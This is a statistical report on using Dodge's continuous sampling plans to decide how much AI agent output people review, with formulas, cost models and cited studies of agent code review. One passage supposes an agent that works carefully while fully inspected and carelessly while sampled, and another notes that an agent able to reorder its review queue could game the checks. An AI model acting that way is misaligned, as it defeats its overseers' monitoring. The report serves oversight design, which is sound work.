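# Continuous sampling plans for reviewing sequential streams of AI agent output

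## How a continuous sampling plan works

A continuous sampling plan is a rule for deciding which items to check when they arrive one after another in a continuous stream. The inspector starts by checking every item. After a long enough unbroken run of good items, the inspector checks only a fraction of them, then returns to checking every item as soon as a bad one is found. Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published the first such plan, known as CSP-1, in "A Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production" (*Annals of Mathematical Statistics*, 1943). To use it, an inspector needs only the required run length, the fraction to check, and a running count of consecutive good items.

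Dodge designed his plan for factories, but statisticians soon applied such plans to office work. *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production* (Girshick, 1948) describes a plan related to CSP-1 that the US Bureau of the Census was using to control errors in coding and card punching. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out whole tasks with little supervision, and it produces a similar stream of work. For example, an agent might finish 1,000 customer-support tasks a week. Somebody is responsible for that output, but reading all of it would use up much of the labour that the agent saves.

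### Batches and moving lines

Sampling inspection was already well developed by 1943, but for batches. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) gave an economical way to judge a lot, which is a batch that a producer submits as a group. They published tables for this in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941). In single sampling, the simpler version, the inspector draws one random sample from the lot and counts the defects. If the count is within an allowed number, the inspector accepts the rest of the lot unchecked. Otherwise, the inspector checks every remaining piece. In either case, the inspector corrects or replaces any bad pieces found. In one of their examples, the lot has 1,000 pieces, the sample has 170, and two defects are allowed. When 0.45 percent of the product is defective, about one lot in 24 fails and requires another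 830 checks, so the average is 205 checks per lot.

Suppose the week's 1,000 support tasks were such a lot. The reviewer could draw the 170 only after the week ended, so either every customer would wait until then or the verdict would come after the replies had gone out. Shorter lots reduce the delay, and Dodge and Romig suggested using an hour's, a half-day's or a day's output for conveyor lines. But such boundaries are only a matter of convenience and don't mark any change in the agent. Girshick also objected that the method assumes a random draw from a lot, while inspectors often want to sample from the sequence of goods as the line makes them.

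Dodge's 1943 plan does not group items into lots. The inspector decides only about the next item, based on the items just before it. Like the lot procedure, the plan applies only where inspection does not destroy the item, as Mikami (1956) noted in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*. The textbook contrast is ammunition, an example used in NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* (a handbook page from the US standards agency). Testing every bullet leaves none to ship, so a rule that may at any moment call for checking everything is useless there. Support replies meet the restriction because reading a reply does not destroy it.

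### The rule, traced by hand

A few words need fixed meanings first. A unit is one piece of agent output that the reviewer judges as a whole, such as a reply or a pull request (a proposed change to shared code). A defect is a failure of a unit to meet the written acceptance criteria, and a unit with a defect is defective, whether it has one or five. The defect rate, *p*, is the share of units that are defective before any inspection. CSP-1 then has two steps:

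1. Review every unit, in order of production, until *i* units in a row are free of defects.
2. From then on review only a fraction *f* of the units and release the others unseen. When a reviewed unit is defective, go back at once to step 1 and start the count again from zero.

Step 1 is full inspection, which the older literature calls screening or 100 percent inspection. Step 2 is the sampling phase. The clearance number, *i*, is how many consecutive defect-free units the reviewer must find before leaving full inspection. The sampling fraction, *f*, is the share of units the reviewer checks during the sampling phase. For the support agent, *i* is 50 and *f* is 1 in 10.

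An example with those settings would be long, so this one uses an invented stream of 24 tasks, a clearance number of 4 and a sampling fraction of 1 in 3. During the sampling phase, the reviewer checks every third task. Tasks 3, 12, 16 and 19 are defective.

| Tasks | Phase | What happens | Clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Full inspection | Reviewer finds no defect | 2 |
| 3 | Full inspection | Reviewer finds a defect and corrects it | 0 |
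| 4–7 | Full inspection | Reviewer finds no defect; sampling begins | 4 |
| 8–9 | Sampling | Both go out unseen | |
| 10 | Sampling | Reviewer finds no defect | |
| 11–12 | Sampling | Both go out unseen, 12 with its defect | |
| 13 | Sampling | Reviewer finds no defect | |
| 14–15 | Sampling | Both go out unseen | |
| 16 | Sampling | Reviewer finds a defect and corrects it; full inspection resumes | 0 |
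| 17–18 | Full inspection | Reviewer finds no defect | 2 |
| 19 | Full inspection | Reviewer finds a defect and corrects it | 0 |
| 20–23 | Full inspection | Reviewer finds no defect; sampling begins | 4 |
| 24 | Sampling | Goes out unseen | |

The reviewer read 17 of the 24 tasks and caught three of the four defective ones. The fourth, task 12, reached its customer unread. Under *MIL-STD-1916*, a US military standard that includes a plan of this type, an inspector accepts each unseen unit and counts it as conforming, but this is a bookkeeping convention and gives no evidence about task 12. CSP-1 doesn't require anyone to go back and check skipped tasks after task 16 fails. The military standard does after a critical failure, when inspectors must check every unit since the last good one they saw. Here they would check tasks 14 and 15, which were both fine, and still miss task 12.

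An agent with a higher defect rate takes longer to reach the clearance number. The support agent gets through a given run of 50 tasks without a defect about three times in five if its defect rate is 1 percent, but only about one time in eight if the rate is 4 percent. A worse agent also returns to full inspection sooner, because reviewers find a defect earlier in the sampling phase. At 1 percent, full inspection lasts about 65 tasks on average and the sampling phase after it about 1,000, compared with about 167 and 250 at 4 percent. The amount of reviewing therefore rises and falls with the defect rate, even if nobody knows or estimates that rate.

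### Three ways to draw the sample

*Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011), a survey of these plans, gives three methods for choosing which units to review. At a rate of one in ten, the reviewer can review each unit independently with probability 1/10 (probability sampling), take every tenth unit (systematic sampling), or divide the stream into consecutive blocks of ten and pick one unit at random from each (random sampling, in Hryniewicz's terminology).

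With all three methods, the reviewer sees the same share of units in the long run, but the gaps between reviews differ. Taking every tenth unit always leaves nine unseen between reviews. With blocks, the gap can reach 18 units if the reviewer draws the first unit of one block and the last of the next. Probability sampling has no maximum gap, and about one gap in 24 is at least 30 units long.

If a certain kind of task recurs at every tenth position, say because a scheduled job files tasks in a fixed order, a reviewer who takes every tenth task will see that kind either every time or never. A fixed interval is also easy to predict. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* (2011), which keeps an older set of US military plans in print, tells inspectors to let the interval vary somewhat and to give every unit an equal chance of selection. Software can easily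 draw random numbers for agent work, so there is little reason to take every tenth task. Random selection within blocks seems the best default because it keeps the reviewer's load even and leaves no long stretch unreviewed.

### What the plan promises

The average fraction inspected (AFI) and the average outgoing quality (AOQ) describe how a plan performs. The AFI is the long-run share of all units that the reviewer inspects, over both phases together. It is always at least the sampling fraction and rises towards one as the agent produces more defects. The AOQ is the long-run share of released units that are still defective after the reviewer has corrected the defects found, so a lower AOQ is better.

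Dodge's formulas give weekly averages for the support agent's 1,000 tasks. At a defect rate of 1 percent, the reviewer reads about 155 tasks, and 8 of the 10 defective ones still go out. At 4 percent, the reviewer reads about 460, and about 22 of the 40 defective tasks go out. At 10 percent, the reviewer reads about 956, and only 4 or 5 of the 100 defective tasks go out. Customers therefore receive the most defective work from a middling agent, because a good agent produces few defects and a bad one is almost always under full inspection.

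The maximum of that curve is the average outgoing quality limit (AOQL), the worst AOQ over all possible constant defect rates. The AOQ depends on the agent's defect rate, which is usually unknown, but the AOQL depends only on the clearance number and the sampling fraction, so the reviewer can calculate it before the agent has done any work. For a clearance number of 50 and a sampling fraction of 1 in 10, the AOQL is about 2.2 percent, which the agent would reach with a defect rate near 4 percent. This is consistent with ASTM's tables, which at the same fraction list an AOQL of 1.90 percent for a clearance number of 57 and 2.90 percent for a clearance number of 38. The concept predates CSP-1; Dodge and Romig dated it to 1927, when it met a practical need in inspecting lots during manufacture.

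The AOQL limits the long-run average outgoing defect rate, so a particular week can be worse even when the plan is working correctly. The AOQL also doesn't account for the costs and savings of review. At a defect rate of 1 percent, the reviewer reads 155 tasks to catch one or two defective ones. Whether that is worth doing depends on the break-even defect rate, at which reviewing a unit costs as much as it saves.

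### What the promise assumes

Dodge derived the limit for a process in statistical control. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, 1959) defines this condition as each item having the same probability *p* of being defective, independently of all other items. For an agent, this means the chance of a defect must stay the same from one output to the next, regardless of whether earlier outputs were defective.

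Agent work can violate statistical control in several ways. Password resets and refund disputes are unlikely to have the same defect rate, so a stream that mixes them has no single *p*. The usual remedy is to sort the work into task classes, which are groups of tasks similar enough for the reviewer to treat each group as having one defect rate. Defects may also not be independent. If the agent's reference material contains an out-of-date refund policy, the agent may get every refund question wrong until someone notices, so the defects cluster. Serial correlation is the degree to which a defective unit makes the next one more likely to be defective, and it is zero under statistical control.

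The defect rate may also change over time. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that CSP-1 still guarantees a limit without statistical control, though it differs from Dodge's. This limit, the unrestricted AOQL, is the worst AOQ possible when the defect rate can change at any time, even in response to the inspection phase. For example, an agent might work carefully during full inspection and carelessly during sampling. The unrestricted limit for the support agent's plan is well above 2.2 percent, so it matters which limit is quoted.

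The published guarantee also assumes that the reviewer corrects or replaces every defective unit found before it goes out. Dodge and Romig further assumed for their lot tables that inspection "never overlooks a defect", and Dodge's formulas for CSP-1 need this assumption too because they treat every reviewed unit as clean. Small departures from the correction assumption have little effect on the guarantee. For example, Hryniewicz notes that if the reviewer discards defective units without replacing them, the formulas hold with *i* − 1 in place of *i*.

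Timing matters far more for a support queue. During full inspection, every reply has to wait for the reviewer, while during sampling only the selected ones do. If the reviewer reads replies only after the agent has sent them, the share of defective replies that reach customers equals the agent's defect rate, no matter how many the reviewer reads.

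## Deciding whether to sample, and what counts as a unit and a defect

Most of the published figures on how people review agent output come from software, because code review leaves a public record. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, an agent proposes a change as a pull request, and reviewers' comments stay attached to it. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, used that record to count who reviews agents' work. They took 33,596 agent-authored pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset, and kept to projects that at least 100 users had starred. They separated human reviewers from automated ones, checking suspicious accounts by hand. They found no recorded review for 61.4 percent of the pull requests and review only by other agents for 22.7 percent. People took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9 percent.

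The first of those figures probably overstates how many changes went unreviewed, because it counts a change as unreviewed if a maintainer read it and merged it without commenting. The last one overstates the human share of review, because it includes people who typed "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), and 28 percent of the human comments were instructions to an agent. Changes written by people also often go unreviewed. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, 29 percent of the agents' changes and 35 percent of the people's had no recorded review.

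Newer figures look better, at least for changes that a project accepted. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 towards about 14 percent by early 2026, roughly the rate for human work. But for 40.1 percent of agent pull requests, the only person who looked was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. Two other studies suggest that much of the review is light. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a hand check of 364 merged agent pull requests, of which 79.1 percent showed no exchange with a reviewer and no changes by one. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension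 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while human review comments per line declined.

Less evidence is available outside software. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners during 2025, and 86 of the survey responses concerned agents in production or pilot use. Of the 31 who answered the question on evaluation, 74 percent relied on people to check outputs and 52 percent used a language model as a judge. In two of the interviewed teams, a model scores its confidence in each response, experts receive the low-confidence ones, and the team checks a random percentage of the rest. As Pan and colleagues describe it, this practice has the sampling half of CSP-1 but lacks the trigger that returns the team to reviewing every unit.

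In July 2026, Tian Pan proposed a stricter rule in *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, published on tianpan.co. Pan argues that teams read whatever looks important, so they don't know what share they inspect and wouldn't notice if the defect rate doubled. Pan recommends lot inspection of the kind Dodge and Romig tabulated. Each lot is a group of similar output, such as a day's 500 ticket summaries, and a published standard sets the sample size. This is a clear improvement on habit, but it brings back the delay that comes with lots and can be slow to adjust. Under the standard's rules, as charted in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)*, inspectors tighten inspection after two of five consecutive batches fail and relax it after ten in a row pass. With weekly lots, ten batches take ten weeks, whereas a reviewer using CSP-1 responds to a single defective unit.

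As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an account of running a continuous sampling plan on agent output, so the case for doing so rests on calculation.

### When review pays for itself

Three costs decide whether review is worthwhile: *c*, the cost of reviewing a unit; *s*, the cost of releasing a defective one; and *r*, the cost of fixing a defective one that the reviewer catches. If the defect rate is *p*, reviewing a unit costs *c* + *pr* on average and releasing it unseen costs *ps*. The two are equal when

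*p* = *c* / (*s* − *r*).

This is the break-even defect rate, which Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, calls break-even quality.

Suppose that reading a support reply takes 10 dollars of a reviewer's time. A bad reply that reaches a customer costs 500 dollars in repeat contacts and lost business, and correcting it beforehand costs 50. Each catch then saves 450 dollars, so the break-even rate is 10/450, or about 2.2 percent. Few teams know *s* precisely, and the result depends heavily on it. If a bad reply costs 250 dollars, the break-even rate is 5 percent, and if it costs 1,000, the rate is about 1.1 percent. A team should try its high and low guesses before debating finer details.

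Suppose the team knows the defect rate and the rate never changes. If it reviews a share *F* of the units, its average cost per unit is *ps* + *F*[*c* − *p*(*s* − *r*)]. The bracket doesn't depend on *F*, so the cost is linear in *F*, and the team should review nothing when the defect rate is below break-even and everything when it is above. Choosing units more cleverly doesn't help, because under statistical control earlier verdicts carry no information about the next unit. If reviewers miss a fixed share of defects, the break-even rate rises, but the cost is still linear in *F*. According to Hryniewicz, statisticians first proved this all-or-nothing result for lots and later for continuous processes, and Vander Wiel and Vardeman extended it to a more general model in 1994.

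For the support agent, the costs per 1,000 tasks, in dollars, are roughly these:

| Defect rate | Review nothing | Review everything | CSP-1 (50, 1 in 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | 10,500 | 5,850 |
| 2.2% | 11,100 | 11,100 | 11,100 |
| 4% | 20,000 | 12,000 | 16,300 |
| 10% | 50,000 | 15,000 | 16,550 |

CSP-1 is not the cheapest choice in any row, though it ties at break-even. It can still save money when the team doesn't know which row applies. Suppose the agent's defect rate is 1 percent half the time and 10 percent the other half, staying at each for months, and the team can't tell which rate is current. Per 1,000 tasks, reviewing nothing then costs 27,500 dollars on average, reviewing everything costs 12,750, and CSP-1 costs about 11,200. A team that always knew the current rate would pay 10,000. If the higher rate is 4 percent instead of 10, CSP-1 saves less than 2 percent compared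 with full review, which hardly justifies running it. If the rate moves between 4 and 10 percent, full review is clearly cheaper than CSP-1 because both rates are above break-even.

Sampling therefore makes sense only when the defect rate could be either above or below the break-even rate. Hryniewicz also concludes that sampling a continuous process can be optimal only if quality varies over time around that point. Anscombe's 1958 cost model, the first published for choosing a CSP-type plan, assumes that the defect rate is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and twice the break-even rate, and that the process deteriorates from time to time. If the rate is unknown but constant, sampling only helps the team find out whether it is above or below break-even, after which the team should review either all of the agent's output or none of it.

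Retraining can move an agent across such a line. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent at Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. Inspection found bad cases at a rate of 6.42 percent in the first version of Keeta's in-house model, and five rounds of retraining brought this down to 1.97 percent. The commercial model it was meant to replace had a rate of 4.60 percent. An external AI model drove the inspection, so these rates also reflect that model's mistakes. At the costs assumed above, the first version and the commercial model would both warrant full review. The last version would fall just short of the line, and a bad update could easily put it back over.

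Girshick, in *A Sequential Inspection Plan for Quality Control*, gives inspection two aims: to remove defective units and to estimate the quality of the product for control purposes. The cost formula counts only the first. If a team stops reviewing because the defect rate is 1 percent, and the rate later rises to 10 percent, the team will find out only through complaints.

### Choosing the unit

According to *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), CSP-1 requires discrete units. These are usually obvious on a production line, but with an agent, somebody has to decide whether a unit is a single action (such as one database query or one refund), a whole task, a pull request, or something larger.

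The choice of unit changes what the plan's numbers mean. Suppose a support task takes ten actions, and each action independently has a 0.5 percent chance of being faulty. About 4.9 percent of tasks then contain a fault. If the unit is an action, a clean run of 50 covers only five tasks, and the agent completes it on more than three in four attempts. If the unit is a task, the same run covers 500 actions, and the agent completes it on about one attempt in twelve. The meaning of the AOQL also depends on the unit. If 2.2 percent of actions are faulty, about a fifth of tasks contain a fault, which is probably more than anyone intended when they agreed to 2.2 percent.

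Actions are also hard to judge individually. An agent may run a useless search, notice the mistake and run a better one, with no harm to the customer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes a tool that waits for a programmer to accept one function from an agent that edits several files, runs commands and revises its plan before proposing a patch. A reviewer who approves each step of such a run separately may never consider whether the result is right.

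Units can also be too large. Bodkin and colleagues, who propose auditing whether people understand the AI-written work they are responsible for, define a contribution by its purpose and effect, so one contribution may include hundreds of agent runs. That definition suits an oral examination of the people responsible, but it would make a poor unit for CSP-1, because 50 consecutive defect-free units might take years to complete and a single error would make a whole unit defective. Size also matters to reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that people were more willing to spend effort on an AI-written pull request if its scope was bounded and it came with a rationale, evidence of testing and an owner. The paper also points out that even a correct change can be hard to review.

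A sensible unit is the smallest piece of work that a reviewer can judge against the written criteria and that the system can hold or release by itself. Agent work often has natural breaks already. Pan and colleagues found that 68 percent of deployed agents run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and the work between two interventions is a good candidate for the unit. For the support agent, the unit is the task, which includes both the reply and whatever the agent did to the customer's account, so a task with the wrong refund is defective even if the reply is polite and describes the refund accurately.

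Individual steps can still be checked when the unit is the whole task. *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, a study of production in several stages, shows that under certain conditions the cheapest plan inspects either the whole batch or none of it at each stage. If one step in the task is known to go wrong often, it may be cheaper to check that step every time and not check the others.

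### Choosing what counts as a defect

The verdict has to be yes or no, but reviewers don't naturally give one in that form. *Who Approved This?*, a 2026 study of a fintech startup, describes a reviewer who approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. The platform recorded two ordinary approvals, and the lead account merged both changes without the fix. Under CSP-1, a conditional approval should count as a defect. The clean run resets to zero, and the unit waits until somebody makes the correction.

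Criteria also need to be definite enough that two reviewers would give the same verdict. "The tests pass" is too vague when a test can pass on one run and fail on the next. At the same startup, a reviewer found a test that failed three times in five on a local machine even though the automated check had passed. The criterion should have been that the tests pass repeatedly.

A refund that was correct yesterday may be wrong today if the policy has changed. Jiang and colleagues judge each failure against the policy in force when it occurred, which is the only fair way to keep the record. A new policy can still raise the defect rate suddenly if the agent keeps applying the old one. It seems prudent to restart full inspection whenever the criteria change, though CSP-1 doesn't require it. Jiang and colleagues also separate the model's own errors from faults in its tools and instructions. The distinction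 matters to whoever has to fix the problem, but reviewers should count both as defects because the customer gets the same bad reply either way.

The remaining choice is whether to count one class of defect or several. Suppose 1 percent of the support agent's replies contain a serious error, and that counting an awkward tone as a defect raises the rate to 6 percent. The reviewer would then read about 710 of the week's 1,000 tasks instead of 155. If an awkward reply costs 20 dollars when released and 5 to fix, the break-even rate for tone alone is 10/15, or 67 percent, far above the rate at which awkward replies occur, so the extra reading isn't worthwhile. Reviewers can correct the tone of the replies they read, but an awkward tone shouldn't reset the count.

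If two kinds of defect both justify review, the reviewer can run two plans on the same stream, each with its own clearance number and its own count of consecutive clean units, and read everything whenever either plan requires it. Tian Pan likewise proposes a different tolerance for each kind of output, such as 4 percent for cosmetic faults in documentation and 0.1 percent for wrong refund decisions. A team shouldn't average a wrong refund and a clumsy sentence into one score, because CSP-1 counts each unit as either defective or not.

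### Putting parallel work in order

CSP-1 counts consecutive units, and "consecutive" needs a definition when 20 copies of an agent work at once. The simplest is the order in which finished units enter a single release queue. Ordering by start time would hold up the count whenever an earlier task was still running. But finishing order tends to put easy tasks first. If 200 tasks start together, the first 50 to finish are likely to be the easy ones, so finding no defects in them is weak evidence about the other 150. Using separate plans for different task classes reduces this problem. Neither the agent nor the reviewer should be able to rearrange the queue, or easy tasks will end up at the front.

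Verdicts may come back in a different order from the tasks. If task 31 is still with a specialist when tasks 32 to 50 have come back clean, the run stands at 30. The system can send out the tasks that have passed, but it shouldn't start sampling until task 31 has its verdict. Delay does more harm during the sampling phase. An agent that finishes 1,000 tasks in a 40-hour week completes 25 an hour, so if the verdict on a defective sample takes four hours, about 90 more tasks go out unreviewed before full inspection resumes. Reviewers should therefore check sampled units first.

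The reviewer also has to decide whether to treat 20 agents as one stream or 20. Each agent finishes only 50 tasks a week, so with separate streams even a flawless agent would spend its whole first week under full inspection. With one stream, the combined defect rate can conceal a faulty agent. If 19 agents have a defect rate of 1 percent and the other has a rate of 10 percent, the combined rate is 1.45 percent, well below break-even. Copies with the same model, instructions and tools can reasonably share a stream, provided the reviewer records which copy produced each defect. A copy with different instructions is a different process and should have its own plan.

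### Errors that sampling cannot cover

If the support agent wrongly deletes a customer's account once in every 10,000 tasks, then at 1,000 tasks a week it makes this error about five times a year. With so few defects, the reviewer reads only about a tenth of the work, so four or five of the deletions go through. The plan still meets its AOQL of 2.2 percent, because the outgoing defect rate is less than 0.01 percent. But the AOQL limits only the average defect rate, so the plan is inadequate if even one such error is unacceptable.

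The cost test supports the same warning. If a wrongful deletion costs 200,000 dollars, the break-even rate is 0.005 percent, half the actual rate, so the team should review everything. If no sum would make up for the error, the break-even rate is effectively zero. Reading 1,000 replies a week to find a rare deletion would be tedious, though, so it is better to require approval for every deletion and leave the rest of the work under CSP-1. Pan and colleagues found similar arrangements among the teams they interviewed. Some outward-facing agents need a person's approval at critical steps, and one team's agent can read the live system and write bug reports but can't modify anything.

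*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 paper on human oversight, goes further and argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors, so people must supervise the work as it happens. This seems too strong for drafted replies, where most of what can go wrong is in the text. But it is right for deletions, because the customer's data may be gone by the time a reviewer reads the agent's account of what it did.

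For the same reason, the system must hold every unit due for review until a reviewer has passed it. This works best if the agent cannot release anything itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a website where each agent output arrives as a proposed change to the files, and the agent can neither publish a page nor write to the live database. Similarly, a support agent can write to a queue of drafts, and separate software can send each draft only when the plan allows it.

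Holding output for review delays it, but many agents can work with the delay. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 66 percent of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 teams interviewed had agents that could work in the background. The other five needed responses in real time, including for voice agents. A team can't hold live speech for review, and a reviewer who listens afterwards can only limit the damage, so *r* becomes the cost of correcting a mistake the customer has already heard. If that is 300 dollars instead of 50, the break-even rate rises from 2.2 to 5 percent. The team can still use a failed sample as a signal to take the agent out of service, but the AOQL no longer applies.

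## Setting the clearance number and the sampling fraction

This report has not yet explained the support agent's settings of 50 and 1 in 10. Dodge's formulas predict how any such pair will perform, provided that the agent's work is in statistical control. *Note on MIL-STD-1235 (ORD) Continuous Sampling Procedures for Markov-Dependent Processes* (Sampath Kumar, 1983) showed that when defects cluster through positive serial correlation, the true AOQL is higher than the formulas give. If the defect rate can change at any time, Lieberman's unrestricted AOQL replaces Dodge's. Under statistical control, a plan's performance follows from the mean lengths of its two phases. In the formulas, *q* = 1 − *p* is the chance that a unit is free of defects.

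### How long each phase lasts

Let *E*ₖ be the mean number of units the reviewer must read to see *k* clean ones in a row. After reaching *k* − 1, the reviewer reads one more. With probability *q* it is clean and the run of *k* is complete. With probability *p* it is defective, and the reviewer starts again from zero and needs another *E*ₖ units on average. Therefore

*E*ₖ = *E*ₖ₋₁ + 1 + *p* *E*ₖ,

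which rearranges to *E*ₖ = (*E*ₖ₋₁ + 1) / *q*. Since *E*₀ is zero, the mean for a run of *i* is 1/*q* + 1/*q*² + … + 1/*q*ⁱ. The sum of this geometric series is the mean length of full inspection:

*u* = (1 − *q*ⁱ) / (*p* *q*ⁱ).

During the sampling phase, a unit sends the reviewer back to full inspection only if the reviewer selects it, which has probability *f*, and it is defective, which has probability *p*. Each unit therefore ends the phase with probability *fp*, and the mean length of the sampling phase is

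*v* = 1 / (*fp*).

The reviewer reads a fraction *f* of those units, which is 1/*p* units on average. For the support agent at a defect rate of 4 percent, *q*⁵⁰ is about 0.130, so *u* is 0.870 / (0.04 × 0.130), or about 167 tasks, and *v* is 250.

If the agent's defect rate doubles, the sampling phase becomes half as long, and full inspection gets longer by a factor that depends on *i*. That factor can be very large because *i* is an exponent. At a defect rate of 10 percent, full inspection lasts about 1,930 tasks with a clearance number of 50, and about 376,000 with a clearance number of 100.

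### The share reviewed and the share that gets through

One full inspection and the sampling phase that follows it make up a cycle. Over many cycles, the share of units reviewed settles at the mean number reviewed per cycle divided by the mean length of a cycle:

AFI = (*u* + *fv*) / (*u* + *v*) = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)*q*ⁱ).

The second form follows because *u* + *fv* simplifies to 1/(*p* *q*ⁱ). Only unreviewed units can go out defective, each with probability *p*. So

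AOQ = *p*(1 − AFI).

For the support agent, with *i* = 50 and *f* = 0.1, the formulas give these results:

| Defect rate | Mean full inspection (tasks) | Mean sampling phase (tasks) | AFI | AOQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 | 1,000 | 15.5% | 0.84% |
| 2% | 87 | 500 | 23.4% | 1.53% |
| 4% | 167 | 250 | 46.1% | 2.16% |
| 6% | 351 | 167 | 71.0% | 1.74% |
| 10% | 1,930 | 100 | 95.6% | 0.44% |

The AOQ peaks at 2.16 percent, when the defect rate is about 4.1 percent. The peak is fairly flat, and the AOQ is still about 2.0 percent at defect rates of 3 and 5 percent. An agent's customers can therefore get nearly the worst quality that the plan allows across a range of defect rates.

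At a defect rate of 10 percent, the reviewer reads everything for almost two weeks at a time, which is a sign that the agent needs repair. ASTM sets a limit on how long full inspection can continue before someone must act. With a sampling fraction of 1 in 10 and an AOQL of 1.90 percent, the supplier must notify the customer and correct the process if inspectors find a defect after 221 or more units of unfinished full inspection. For an AOQL of 2.90 percent, the limit is 164 units. A comparable limit for the support agent would be about 200 tasks. Full inspection lasts longer than that about 0.3 percent of the time at a defect rate of 1 percent, 28 percent of the time at 4 percent and 92 percent of the time at 10 percent. A team that adopts this limit will therefore usually catch a bad agent within a day or two, while seldom interrupting a good one.

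### Nine released for each one caught

The sampling phase lasts 1/(*fp*) units on average and the reviewer reads 1/*p* of them. The rest go out unseen, and a share *p* of those are defective. The mean number of defective units released in a sampling phase is therefore

*p* × (1/(*fp*) − 1/*p*) = 1/*f* − 1.

The average number of defective tasks that go out before the reviewer catches one depends on the sampling fraction, not on the agent's defect rate. With a sampling fraction of 1 in 10, the average is nine, spread over about 1,000 tasks if the defect rate is 1 percent and about 100 tasks if it is 10 percent.

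Under probability sampling, each defective task has a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so the number that get past the reviewer before the first catch depends only on those draws. That number averages nine but varies widely. In one sampling phase out of ten, the reviewer catches the first defective task, and in about one out of eight, 20 or more get past before the first catch. The average doesn't depend on a constant defect rate or on independence between defects, so it remains nine when those assumptions fail, as long as nobody can predict the draws. Under statistical control, the other two ways of drawing the sample give the same average, or very nearly.

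A team can also use the result to keep a running estimate of missed defects. If the reviewer has found six defective tasks during sampling phases this quarter, about 54 others probably went out. The estimate is rough, but the team can make it without knowing the defect rate or doing extra reviews.

The clearance number has no effect on the nine. It affects how often the reviewer gets into a sampling phase at all. Dividing the defective units released per cycle by the length of a cycle gives the AOQ again:

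AOQ = (1/*f* − 1) / (*u* + *v*).

With a clearance number *i* of 50 and a sampling fraction *f* of 1/10, a stream with a 4 percent defect rate lets through an average of 9 defective outputs per cycle of about 417, so the outgoing defect rate is 2.16 percent. The sampling fraction determines the average number of defective outputs missed per cycle, and a larger clearance number makes the cycles longer. A team that lowers *f* can therefore hold the average outgoing quality limit (AOQL) steady by raising *i*.

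### From a quality limit to a pair of settings

Most teams would rather start from the limit and work back to the settings. For this, they need the defect rate at which the AOQ is highest, which Dodge called *p*₁. As the defect rate rises, the AFI rises at the rate *i* × AFI × (1 − AFI) / *q*. Differentiating *p*(1 − AFI) then gives

(1 − AFI) × (1 − *i p* × AFI / *q*).

This is zero at the peak, where the AFI must equal *q*/(*ip*). Putting that value into the formula for AOQ gives AOQL = *p*₁ − (1 − *p*₁)/*i*, and solving for *p*₁ gives the first design equation:

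*p*₁ = (1 + *i* × AOQL) / (*i* + 1).

The second comes from the AFI formula. Since AFI/(1 − AFI) is *f* / ((1 − *f*)*q*ⁱ) at any defect rate, and equals (1 − *p*₁)/(*i* × AOQL) at the peak,

*f* = (1 − *p*₁)ⁱ⁺¹ / (*i* × AOQL + (1 − *p*₁)ⁱ⁺¹).

Suppose the team wants an AOQL of 2 percent and accepts a clearance number of 50. Then *i* × AOQL is 1, and *p*₁ is 2/51, or 3.92 percent. Raising 49/51 to the power 51 gives 0.130, so *f* is 0.130/1.130, or about 0.115. As a check, with these settings and a defect rate of 3.92 percent, the AFI is 49 percent, so the outgoing defect rate is 51 percent of 3.92 percent, or 2.00 percent.

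A sampling fraction of 0.115 is about 1 in 8.7. Software can select each task with probability 0.115 as easily as any other, though this fraction would be awkward on a factory floor and the published tables list only fractions such as 1/7 and 1/10. If the team prefers to keep 1 in 10, it needs a clearance number of 54. The support agent's own settings give an AOQL of 2.16 percent, slightly above a 2 percent limit.

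### Many pairs, one limit

For any clearance number, the design equations give a sampling fraction that achieves the required AOQL, so one of the two must be chosen on other grounds. ASTM's table for an AOQL of 1.90 percent lists eleven pairs, from a clearance number of 15 with one unit in 2 sampled to 165 with one unit in 200. The table below shows five of them, and its last three columns apply the formulas above to the support agent. The final column gives the chance that the reviewer finds no defect in the next 200 tasks, a day's work, if the agent's defect rate jumps to 10 percent during a sampling phase.

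| Sampling fraction | Clearance number | AFI at 1% | AFI at 4% | Chance of missing a jump for a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 15 | 54% | 65% | under 0.1% |
| 1/5 | 38 | 27% | 54% | 2% |
| 1/10 | 57 | 16% | 53% | 13% |
| 1/25 | 86 | 9% | 58% | 45% |
| 1/100 | 135 | 4% | 71% | 82% |

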